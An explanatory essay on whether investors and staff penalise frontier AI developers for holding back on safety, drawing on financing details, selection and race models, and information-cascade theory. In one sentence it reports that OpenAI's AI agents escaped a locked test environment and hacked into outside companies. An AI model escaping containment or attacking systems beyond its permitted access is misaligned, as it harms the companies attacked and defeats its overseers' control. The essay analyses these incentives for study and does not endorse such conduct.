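# Market selection against caution among frontier AI developers and their funders

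## What holding back means and how AI developers are financed

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They depend on outside capital because they need large sums years before a model earns anything. They also compete for a small number of skilled researchers. Market selection against caution is the idea that investors and staff abandon developers that hold back for safety reasons, so less cautious companies come to dominate. The same pressure may act on investors, since a fund that refuses to back fast-moving developers could lose clients to a fund that backs them.

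According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower progress on September 12, 2026, and the leaders of three rivals backed him within nine hours: Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Anthropic was then preparing its stock-market debut, which became the largest on record, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026).

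### The forms of holding back

A developer holds back when, for safety reasons, it gives up revenue or competitive position by delaying a model's training, delaying or withholding its release, or restricting what customers may do with it. The most direct form is slowing training. OpenAI paused its own model training in the summer of 2026 after its AI agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A developer can also spend extra months testing a finished model before selling it, or keep it off the market altogether. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades.

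Restricting use is the form of caution with the best-documented commercial cost so far. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic has told investors that the dispute may lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. The refusal restricted use and lost the company business, though it is debatable whether the motive was safety or political principle.

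The last form, moving staff and computing power from new capabilities to safety work, is harder to see from outside. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Moving a tenth of such a budget to safety tests would take almost $1 billion of computing away from a developer's next models every six months. Some of that safety work would also improve the product, so only part of it would count as a sacrifice.

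Many developers are slow without holding back. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, a poor result by its own standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributes this to a period of weaker model quality and a strong rival product from OpenAI, and does not blame caution. Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer delayed for safety or because it lacked skill or money, and a company that is behind schedule has a motive to say it is being careful.

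Calling for caution is different from holding back. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was to admit embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with continuing, employee-like access to the company. This requires some management time and some loss of privacy, but it delays no model unless the company acts on what the assessors find. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, notes that Anthropic had agreed to $517 billion of computing commitments in the eleven months through August. Randall also quotes the equity analyst Gil Luria, who doubted that investors would mind the calls for a slowdown, because the companies were not offering to give up share offerings, computing power or training.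 Luria's remark fits OpenAI less well, because Altman had just postponed the company's listing until at least 2027, saying it had too much safety work to do.

### Why developers need outside capital

Computing power is the main expense, and developers must order it long before they know what it will earn. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations came to $900.9 billion in November 2026, most of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Amodei has said that ordering too little capacity sends customers to competitors, while ordering too much leaves the company unable to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which means it expects to grow faster than planned about nine times in ten.

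Kahn reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, while the company must pay much of its computing bill regardless of how much capacity it uses. Its obligations for the coming year average about $5.9 billion a month, compared with revenue of about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026. Holding back is expensive for a developer in this position because if it shelves a model for three months, it loses the sales and still owes most of the bill.

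Such a company can still have large cash reserves. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed for its share offering and still had $131 billion on hand. Even with no revenue, that would cover the next year's computing obligations almost twice over, leaving aside wages and other costs. A developer with this much cash can afford a pause, but it needs new capital or fast growth to meet the following years' commitments, which are the ones that keep it at the frontier.

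### Funding rounds, valuations and share offerings

A private company raises money in funding rounds, in which it sells new shares to investors at a negotiated price. The price per share multiplied by the number of shares in existence is the company's valuation, and a "post-money" valuation includes the new cash. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. The investors therefore valued the existing business at $900 billion and received 6.7% of the company (65/965). If they had valued it a fifth lower, at $720 billion, the same $65 billion would have bought them 8.3% (65/785). The founders, staff and earlier investors would have given up about 1.5% more of the company for the same money.

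A funding round raises less than the company's valuation, and the cash that arrives can be less than the announced size of the round. OpenAI finished a $122 billion round in the spring of 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. The Information pointed out that the $122 billion consisted of commitments, with Amazon paying $15 billion of its $50 billion at the start and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, spreading its $30 billion over three payments.

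An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which anyone can trade them on an exchange. In the United States, the company must first file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the securities regulator, describing its finances and risks. Companies often submit a confidential draft first, as Anthropic (2026) did on June 1. An IPO raises money and gives earlier investors and employees a market for their shares.

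### The funders and their hold

Venture capital funds invest other people's money in young private companies and hope to sell their stakes later for many times what they paid. A big stake often brings a seat on the board, but investors usually have more influence through the next funding round, because new investors wonder what an existing investor knows if it declines to take part. In a round as large as OpenAI's, venture funds invested alongside quite different institutions. AlgeriaTech's *The Largest Private Round in History* lists the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz as a co-lead beside SoftBank, the private equity firm TPG, the mutual-fund manager T. Rowe Price and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company with state backing. State-backed and sovereign funds invest a government's wealth. They want a return and often a place for their country in the industry, and their influence comes from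 how much money they can offer or refuse.

Cloud and chip companies invest the largest amounts and have the most mixed motives. They want their stake to gain value, but they also want the developer to rent their data centers and buy their chips. Part of their investment may be cloud credits, which the developer can spend only on the investor's own computing services. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. According to the report, the three cloud companies, which also build their own AI models, had invested more than $20 billion in total. In return they received equity, a share of revenue, and certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. Amazon later made a similar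 deal with OpenAI. *AWS Secures a Strategic Advantage Through Its Latest OpenAI Partnership Extension* (Belkhit, 2026) reports that the deal made Amazon the only outside cloud provider for OpenAI Frontier, a platform on which businesses build and manage AI agents.

Investors also gain leverage over a developer by attaching conditions to their payments. Of Amazon's $50 billion, $35 billion depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). AlgeriaTech reports that the milestone is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Under those terms, when Altman postponed the listing for safety work, he also delayed one of the two events that would release the money.

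Lenders want interest and repayment. They gain nothing extra if a developer wins the race, so a cautious borrower may suit them, as long as caution doesn't interrupt the revenue that pays the debt. They can influence a developer through the terms of a loan and by refusing to lend again. In AI, the lender is often also a supplier. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon as potential financing for Anthropic's own data centers.

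Public shareholders can vote or sell their shares, but their votes count for little at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. Selling still matters because a falling share price means the company must issue more shares to raise the same amount, and it reduces the pay of employees who hold stock. Analysts already treat caution as relevant to a company's value. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, one advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what the company earns from its most capable models.

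How much power funders have over AI developers is in dispute. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, a forum post from a 2024 training program for AI safety researchers, raises the possibility that developers have largely freed themselves from their investors. A reader replied that Microsoft had no formal power over OpenAI when the board dismissed Altman in 2023, but could credibly threaten to hire OpenAI's staff and rebuild its products. If the reader is right, looking only at board seats and voting rights will understate funders' power.

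### Selection, adaptation and herding

Suppose half of all developers hold back, and funders and staff gradually leave them until they control only a tenth of the industry's computing power. The industry has become less cautious although no company has changed its behavior. This is selection, a change in the mix of firms. Now suppose the cautious half instead shorten their safety tests to keep their funders. The industry again becomes less cautious, but through adaptation, and every firm may keep its share of the capital. Herding occurs when funders copy one another, as when an investor who privately thinks a developer's delay was wise sells because other investors are selling. Herding can speed up selection, but it can also push money toward a cautious firm that happens to be popular with investors.

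The 2024 forum post accepts that selection favors companies that put profit first, since they go bankrupt less often and raise money more easily. But it adds that this selection works only on average and over long periods, and that investors regularly fail to stop individual companies from ruining themselves. This is a serious limitation for AI, because the relevant decisions, such as whether to train one dangerous model, may take only weeks.

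A developer that slows down alone gives its rivals a lead, and its funders can move to those rivals. When all developers slow down together, a funder who dislikes the delay can leave the industry but can't move to a faster competitor. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, describes every company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to support international work on tools for slowing down together. The Associated Press observed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) that the companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared them to do so, writing that if they waited for the government, people would know the whole thing was an attempt to capture the regulators.

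### What a caution penalty would look like

The caution penalty is the capital, valuation or staff that a developer loses by holding back. It could show up as a smaller funding round, a lower share price, a higher interest rate, or a run of resignations soon after a delay. The penalty is hard to measure because nobody can observe how the same company would have done if it had not held back.

Anthropic's own valuation doesn't show whether investors penalized or rewarded it for holding back. In September 2026 it was considering an offering at around $2 trillion, and in November it sold shares at a price that implied about $1.5 trillion, still well above its $965 billion valuation in May. Growth had slowed in the third quarter for reasons that Mowshowitz traces to the product. OpenAI had also lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private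 Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), which suggests that investors had become less enthusiastic about the whole sector. OpenAI is also a poor comparison because its chief executive had endorsed the same slowdown.

Two further problems bias the evidence against showing a penalty for holding back. Well-funded companies can most easily hold back, so caution and generous funding may appear together even if caution repels funders. A developer that expects a severe penalty will probably not hold back at all, so the recorded cases are mostly those with small penalties.

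A penalty for holding back, if one exists, is not necessarily a market failure, which economists define as a case where prices leave out costs or benefits to other people. Anthropic has warned investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so some of the loss would fall on people who own no shares in any developer. Funders who punish a delay that prevents such an incident are ignoring losses that others would bear. But many people think that much holding back prevents nothing, or does harm by postponing medical advances or, as Sacks argues, by letting adversaries catch up. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. By his reasoning, an investor who left a developer for pausing that year would have had a good reason.

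## Formal models of when cautious firms lose ground

Cautious firms can lose ground even if no investor dislikes caution. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that markets select firms by the profits they make, whatever their owners were trying to do. He argued that under uncertainty no firm can work out which decision will maximize its profit, though economists of his day usually assumed that firms did so. Each decision has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges overlap. Economists can still predict which kinds of firm will become common, because firms that lose money disappear.

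His illustration has thousands of travelers leaving Chicago by roads they pick at random. Only one road has gas stations, so after a while the only people still driving are on that road, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight they never had. If the gas supplies move to another road, the traffic moves too, through selection rather than adaptation, because no driver has changed route. In AI, the equivalent of gas is capital. If funders put money where revenue grows fastest, fast-growing developers will make up more and more of the industry, including any that grow fast because they test less, even if the funders have no opinion about testing.

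Alchian pointed out that a firm only has to beat its actual competitors, so a field of slow, careful developers could all prosper until a faster one entered. He thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more often profits go to the "venturesome and lucky" instead of to careful people who gather facts. That makes a long run of success weak evidence of good judgment. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss has drawn level. After ten years, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing. A developer that has skipped safety tests for years without an accident may have been lucky, like the players who are still ahead.

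The argument does not specify how fast selection works, and it covers only behavior that some firm tries. Alchian noted that how common a behavior becomes depends on both how often firms try it and how well it survives. Cautious developers could therefore be rare because few people start them, even if funders treat them no worse than other developers.

### Investors who underestimate risk

A similar question arises about funders. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models how investors with mistaken beliefs can prosper, contrary to economists' long-standing argument that they lose money to better-informed investors and eventually drop out. The model's "noise traders" misjudge how much returns vary. They dislike risk about as much as rational investors do, and their trades don't move prices. They take too much risk and also spend more,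 yet the probability that they eventually hold a large share of all wealth is close to one.

*The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003) explains how underestimating risk can make an investor's wealth grow faster. Wealth compounds fastest at a particular level of risk, and most rational investors deliberately hold less risk than that because they dislike large losses. An investor who underestimates the risk holds more of it, and so may be closer to the level that maximizes growth.

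Suppose a stock returns 6% a year more than a safe asset, with a standard deviation of 20% (a variance of 0.04). If an investor keeps a fraction w of their wealth in the stock, their wealth has a long-run growth rate of 0.06w − 0.02w² above the safe rate. The second term is the drag from volatility. For example, a 50% loss followed by a 50% gain leaves an investor with 75% of the original sum. Growth peaks at w = 1.5, which requires borrowing. A rational investor with a risk aversion of 3, on the scale economists commonly use, chooses w = 0.06/(3 × 0.04) = 0.5, and their wealth grows at 2.5% above the safe rate. An equally risk-averse investor who thinks the variance is half its true size chooses w = 1 and gets 4%. The mistaken investor has an 86% chance of being richer than the rational one after 50 years and a 98% chance after 200. But an investor who thinks the variance is less than a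 fifth of its true size takes so much risk that the rational investor's wealth grows faster.

The rational investor in this example has made no mistake. His share of total wealth shrinks because he gave up some growth to avoid bad outcomes.

The result depends on its assumptions. Kogan and colleagues let the mistaken investors affect prices, and studied errors about average growth instead of variance. Moderate optimists still ended up with nearly all the wealth, while pessimists and strong optimists fell behind. But if rational investors already hold the growth-maximizing amount of risk, anyone with mistaken beliefs falls behind. Kogan and colleagues also cite work by Sandroni and by Blume and Easley, in which mistaken investors die out when everyone consumes part of their wealth along the way.

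The assumption about prices fits AI badly, because a funder as large as Amazon surely affects the price of a round. In Kogan and colleagues' model, a pessimist who keeps betting on rare bad outcomes can influence the share price long after losing almost everything, because a small sum can buy a large bet on an unlikely event. Cautious funders might keep some influence over prices in the same way, if they can find someone to take such bets. That is difficult while a developer is private, because outsiders have few ways to bet against its shares.

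### Growth, failure and shared disasters

The same reasoning applies to developers. Suppose cautious developers grow 20% a year and never fail, while incautious ones grow 30% a year but each has a probability p of failing completely each year. The cautious group then multiplies by 1.2 each year and the incautious group by 1.3 × (1 − p) on average, so the incautious group gains share in expectation if p is below 1 − 1.2/1.3, or about 7.7%.

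At p = 5%, the incautious group grows by a factor of 1.235 a year, or about 2.87 over five years, compared with 2.49 for the cautious group. Only 77% of the incautious firms survive the five years, but their growth more than makes up for the failures. If the groups start out equal in size, the incautious share rises slowly, from 50% to just under 54% in five years, and the incautious group would need about 24 years to become twice as large as the cautious one. Adaptation could be much faster, since a board can decide to shorten safety tests in an afternoon. Because the growth rates are invented, the example shows that selection can work against caution, but not how strongly it does so among AI developers.

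It also relies on averages, which are informative when there are many firms that fail independently. Frontier AI has only a handful of firms. A single incautious developer would have a 77% chance of growing 3.7-fold in five years and a 23% chance of failing in that time. If several incautious developers used similar methods and failed in the same year, the industry could suddenly become more cautious.

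The model can also include a disaster that destroys all developers alike, with probability q each year. The cautious group's average growth factor becomes 1.2 × (1 − q), and the incautious group's becomes 1.3 × (1 − p) × (1 − q). The ratio between them is still 1.3 × (1 − p)/1.2 because (1 − q) cancels, so shared harm doesn't affect selection, however large it is. At q = 20%, both groups shrink on average over five years, the cautious one to 82% of its original size and the incautious one to 94%. The incautious group is still 15% larger than the cautious one, as it would be without the shared disaster. The cancellation holds even if the incautious firms alone cause the disaster, because it destroys the cautious firms too.

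For funders, the result depends on how far the harm spreads. If a disaster wiped out AI developers but spared other companies, a fund that had kept its money elsewhere would come out ahead, and selection among funders would then depend on q. If the disaster also destroyed the fund's other investments, q would cancel for funders too.

### Races between developers

A developer that thinks ahead has a reason to avoid a disaster that would destroy it along with its rivals, even though selection doesn't reward it for doing so. Economists and AI researchers have modeled technology races to work out when that reason is strong enough to slow a developer down.

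*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

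When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing to an equally safe rival, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the team would have won anyway one time in n, and the cut makes those wins more dangerous. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or choose complete safety if μ/(en) is 1 or more. Safety therefore falls with more teams (n) or more enmity (e). It rises with μ, because skill then matters more relative to cutting safety.

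The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the danger because a team has more reason to cut corners if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. But when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes a disaster less likely, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

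When teams know their own capabilities, the most capable team always wins in this model, just as it would if everyone chose complete safety. Cutting corners doesn't change any team's place in the race, but it makes the winner more dangerous. This is adaptation without selection, so a cautious developer that keeps its market share may still be under pressure and may have kept that share by becoming less cautious.

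The teams in this model choose their safety level once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two profit-maximizing firms adjust how fast they develop capability at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). Safety advances at a fixed speed g, between zero and one. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β.

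The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", the constant risk of disaster that would make a permanent race worth the same as it is under the actual risk. Below (1 − g)(α − β), two firms that are level with each other and with safety cannot keep to a safe pace forever, because either would gain by racing. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. Between these values, both are possible. For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fear of a shared disaster can therefore restrain firms without a regulator if the risk is high enough.

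In the middle range, both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Fudenberg and Koh analyze a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The caution penalty is just 1.5%, but a firm that cares only about profit will still race.

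They also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, information makes things worse, because each team chooses only once and can use information about a rival only to decide how many corners to cut. Firms that keep choosing can also use it to check that the rival is still holding back.

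In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms agree on the size of the risk. If real developers disagree, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to race. It gains on the others in every year without a disaster, and a disaster would leave no developer to profit from having judged the risk correctly. Selection could therefore remove the developers whose foresight makes pacing possible.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds safety spending and regulation. Each of N developers chooses how much computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Finishing earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them have at stake. Each developer considers only one Nth of the danger that its speed adds to the industry, while none of that danger affects which developers market selection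 favors.

Gan calculates how much danger another month of delay must remove for a developer to accept it. The threshold is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers, the threshold is about 8.3% a month: 0.25% from discounting, 0.5% from ignoring most of the shared danger, and 7.5% from the contest for the prize. If one rule set the same pace for everybody, the threshold would be 0.25%, because one of them would win the prize whatever the pace.

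In Gan's baseline, the three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months, with a 6% chance. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating them from data. He chose κ so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research, a share he had assumed. The results show how a race could be this dangerous, but they don't measure how dangerous the actual race is.

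It is also uncertain how much of the danger comes from the prize. Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39%. The benefit of delay depends on safety research making progress in the extra time. If it makes none, slowing down increases the risk in Gan's model, because the world is exposed to dangerous systems for longer.

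In Gan's model, when every developer must devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Developers respond by raising research's share from 50% to 75%, which leaves no computing power for serving customers. A company with Anthropic's computing bills could hardly stop selling its products, but Gan's developers can because revenue during the race doesn't count toward their payoff. The model may therefore exaggerate how far real companies would offset a safety requirement.

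Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six AI and chip companies agreed to safety controls and audits in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model the developers race as fast as before. Restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partially in response. If the prize is small compared with what the developers own regardless of who wins, rivals may speed up in response to a small slowdown.

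None of these race models includes funders as separate actors who can take their money elsewhere. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important* suggests that investors' influence varies by company, type of decision and timescale, which would make it hard to add them realistically. Safety spending is often missing as well. Fudenberg and Koh treat safety progress as arriving from outside at a fixed rate, and so does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of a race between two identical players. A firm in either model cannot make itself safer by spending more on safety research.

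### When caution survives

Cautious developers can gain market share if customers will pay for caution. In the growth example with p = 5%, they gain share once they grow faster than 23.5% a year, so a reputation for reliability that added four percentage points to their growth would be enough. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing companies build products on it. Competition generally leads the product companies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work. Frontier developers are often in the provider's position, although they also sell their own products. Customers are also more likely to pay for a model that avoids costly mistakes in their own business than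 for one that is less likely to harm strangers.

Cautious firms can also outgrow incautious ones if the harm from accidents falls mainly on the firms that cause them. In the growth example, raising p from 5% to 10% reduces the incautious group's five-year growth from 2.87-fold to 2.19-fold, below the cautious group's 2.49-fold. A 20% yearly risk of a disaster that destroys everyone would not give the cautious group this advantage. Legal liability could therefore change which developers grow, because it can shift the cost of an accident back to the firm that caused it.

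Patient capital helps cautious developers when the consequences of carelessness take time to appear. Suppose incautious developers grow 30% a year for five years without failures, while cautious ones grow 20% a year, and in the sixth year 40% of the incautious developers collapse. After five years the incautious group is 3.7 times its original size and the cautious group 2.5 times, so a fund that has to show results by then will prefer incautious developers. After six years the figures are 2.90 and 2.99. Cautious developers end up ahead only if their funders stay through the sixth year. An impatient fund could still do well by selling its incautious shares in the fifth year, as long as the buyers didn't foresee the collapse.

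The race models differ on how much patience matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that discount future profits less are more willing to pace, provided that the risk grows as capability pulls further ahead of safety. In Gan's model, removing discounting lowers a racing developer's threshold only from about 8.3% to 7.5% a month, because nearly all of the threshold comes from the prize. Patient funders would therefore do little to slow the race in Gan's model unless they also cared less about which developer won. Amazon, which has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, has less reason to care which one wins than a fund that has backed only one of them.

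## Formal models of herding among investors and managers

Funders may herd when they decide whether to join a funding round or sell a developer's shares. Economists have modeled several ways herding can arise, and in most of them every investor behaves rationally.

### True and apparent herding

Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, say an investor herds if learning whether others have invested reverses the decision she would have made on her own. They contrast this with "spurious herding", in which investors act alike because they face the same facts. For example, a rise in interest rates makes shares less attractive to everyone, so many investors can sell at once without imitating each other. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2008), in *Thought and Behavior Contagion in Capital Markets*, use a wider definition that covers any similarity in behavior produced by interaction,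 including cases where one person's action changes what another stands to gain. By this definition, a depositor who joins a bank run because other people's withdrawals endanger his savings is herding, even if he has judged the bank's position correctly.

The distinction affects how much can be inferred from a caution penalty. If ten funds sell a developer's shares after a delay, the fall in price reflects ten judgments if each fund worked out for itself that the delay will cost revenue, but only one if nine of them copied the first. Researchers can rarely tell from trading data which happened. Bikhchandani and Sharma suggest allowing for public news and then checking whether investors' decisions still move together, but even if they do, the investors' motives remain unknown. Because every share sold has a buyer, a whole market can't herd in one direction, so researchers need to study a fairly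 small group of similar investors who can see one another's decisions. The funders of frontier AI fit that description better than most shareholders do, because they are few and the investors in the largest rounds are publicly named.

### Information cascades

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing one after another between two restaurants. They all start out believing that the odds are 51% to 49% that restaurant A is better than restaurant B. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favor B, but the one person whose tip favors A chooses first. The second person's tip cancels out the first person's, so she falls back on the initial odds and goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem she did. All 100 end up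 at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, gave this process its usual name, an informational cascade. A cascade begins when a person's best choice no longer depends on their own information. People in the model choose in a fixed order and see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. In a cascade, they ignore their own evidence because the choices they have seen outweigh it, not because they care about conformity or reputation.

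Suppose funders decide one after another whether to join a round for a developer that has just delayed a model. The investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and each funder's private research is right two times in three. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a funder follows their own research, as in Banerjee's model. The first two funders both follow their own research, because the second's findings either agree with the first's or cancel them out. If both decline, a third funder with favorable findings counts two negative results against one positive and also declines. Every later funder is in the same position, so two matching choices are enough to start a cascade.

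The first two funders are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. With probability 4/9 they disagree, and the third funder is in the same position as the first. There is a 98% chance that a cascade has begun by the tenth funder. One cascade in five is wrong, whereas a funder working alone is wrong one time in three. But cascades still waste most of the available information. If 101 funders pooled their research and went with the majority, they would be wrong about three times in 10,000. In a cascade, the hundredth refusal adds nothing to the evidence from the two funders who started it.

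The error rate depends on details that look minor. In Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's model, undecided people toss a coin, so the third funder can't be sure that the second funder's choice reflected his own research, and the share of wrong cascades rises to two in seven. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, show that a slightly better-informed first mover makes matters worse, because the second person defers to her at once and so does everybody after him. The whole group then relies on one person's evidence, and in the funding example nearly one cascade in three would be wrong. They note that, according to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which limited the influence of the most senior. Funding rounds often follow the opposite order, with a prominent lead investor committing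 first.

Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. The 2021 survey cites field experiments in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own information. It also cites research on transplant patients who refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused them.

Cascades among AI funders would require that funders can see earlier decisions and that each knows something the others don't. Announced funding rounds meet the first condition. The second is more doubtful, because funders read many of the same benchmark results and financial filings. If they have little private information to ignore, their agreement is mostly apparent herding, in which investors make similar decisions because they have similar information.

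A cascade also lasts only if feedback is slow. An earlier survey, *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001), lists events that can end a cascade, such as public news, visible results or the arrival of someone better informed. AI developers ship products often, so a mistaken belief that a delay had ruined a company's sales might last only a few months. A mistaken belief that a developer's safety precautions were unnecessary could last much longer, because years without an accident are weak evidence about rare disasters.

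Cascades are fragile, and this prediction best distinguishes them from independent agreement. After two refusals the odds against the investment are four to one, and they stay there however many more funders refuse. One favorable public finding, if it is as reliable as one funder's research, cuts them to two to one. The next funder whose own findings are favorable then sees balanced evidence and invests, which breaks the cascade. If a hundred funders had each reached the negative view through their own research, one such finding would hardly change the odds. Unlike independent judgments, cascades also depend on who decides first.

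Banerjee found that a group could do better if its first few members had to decide without seeing one another's choices. Those members would then follow their own information, and later members could learn from it. For a funding round, this would mean collecting the first commitments in secret and announcing them together.

### What prices and timing do to cascades

In these models, the price of investing stays the same no matter how many people have already invested. Bikhchandani and Sharma consider this assumption reasonable for some foreign direct investment but not for shares, and they use work by Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky to show how price changes prevent a cascade. Suppose a share is worth either +1 or −1 with equal probability, its price starts at zero, and private research is again right two times in three. When the first investor buys, dealers infer that her findings were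 favorable and raise the price to 1/3, the share's expected value given one favorable finding. The next investor values the share at 3/5 and buys if his own findings are favorable, but values it at zero and won't pay 1/3 if they are unfavorable. His choice reveals his findings, so the price adjusts again and no cascade starts.

Avery and Zemsky also found an exception in which herding and mispricing can occur even though the price adjusts after every trade. If nobody knows how well informed the other traders are, poorly informed ones may mistake one another's trades for those of experts.

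Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, accept part of the price objection. In their model with prices and a fixed order of moves, investors no longer herd into investing, but they can still herd into not investing. Once opinion is pessimistic enough, even an investor with good news doesn't find the project worthwhile. Informed investors then stop trading, so no new information reaches the price.

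Chari and Kehoe's main reply is that real investors can usually choose when to commit. Those who wait can learn from other people's decisions, but they forgo returns in the meantime. Chari and Kehoe show that investors facing this choice may rush in after very little good news. Once the first informed investor has committed, the others all commit too, although they would have waited if each new finding were going to become public. Investment herds therefore return even when prices adjust. The result relies on decisions being irrevocable, so it applies better to a stake in a private company than to a listed share, which its owner can quickly sell.

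Investors could avoid the problem by telling one another what they know, but Chari and Kehoe explain in an appendix why investors might not be honest. If early investors earn more when fewer people join them, an investor with good news gains by reporting bad news. Funders competing for places in a popular AI funding round have a similar motive.

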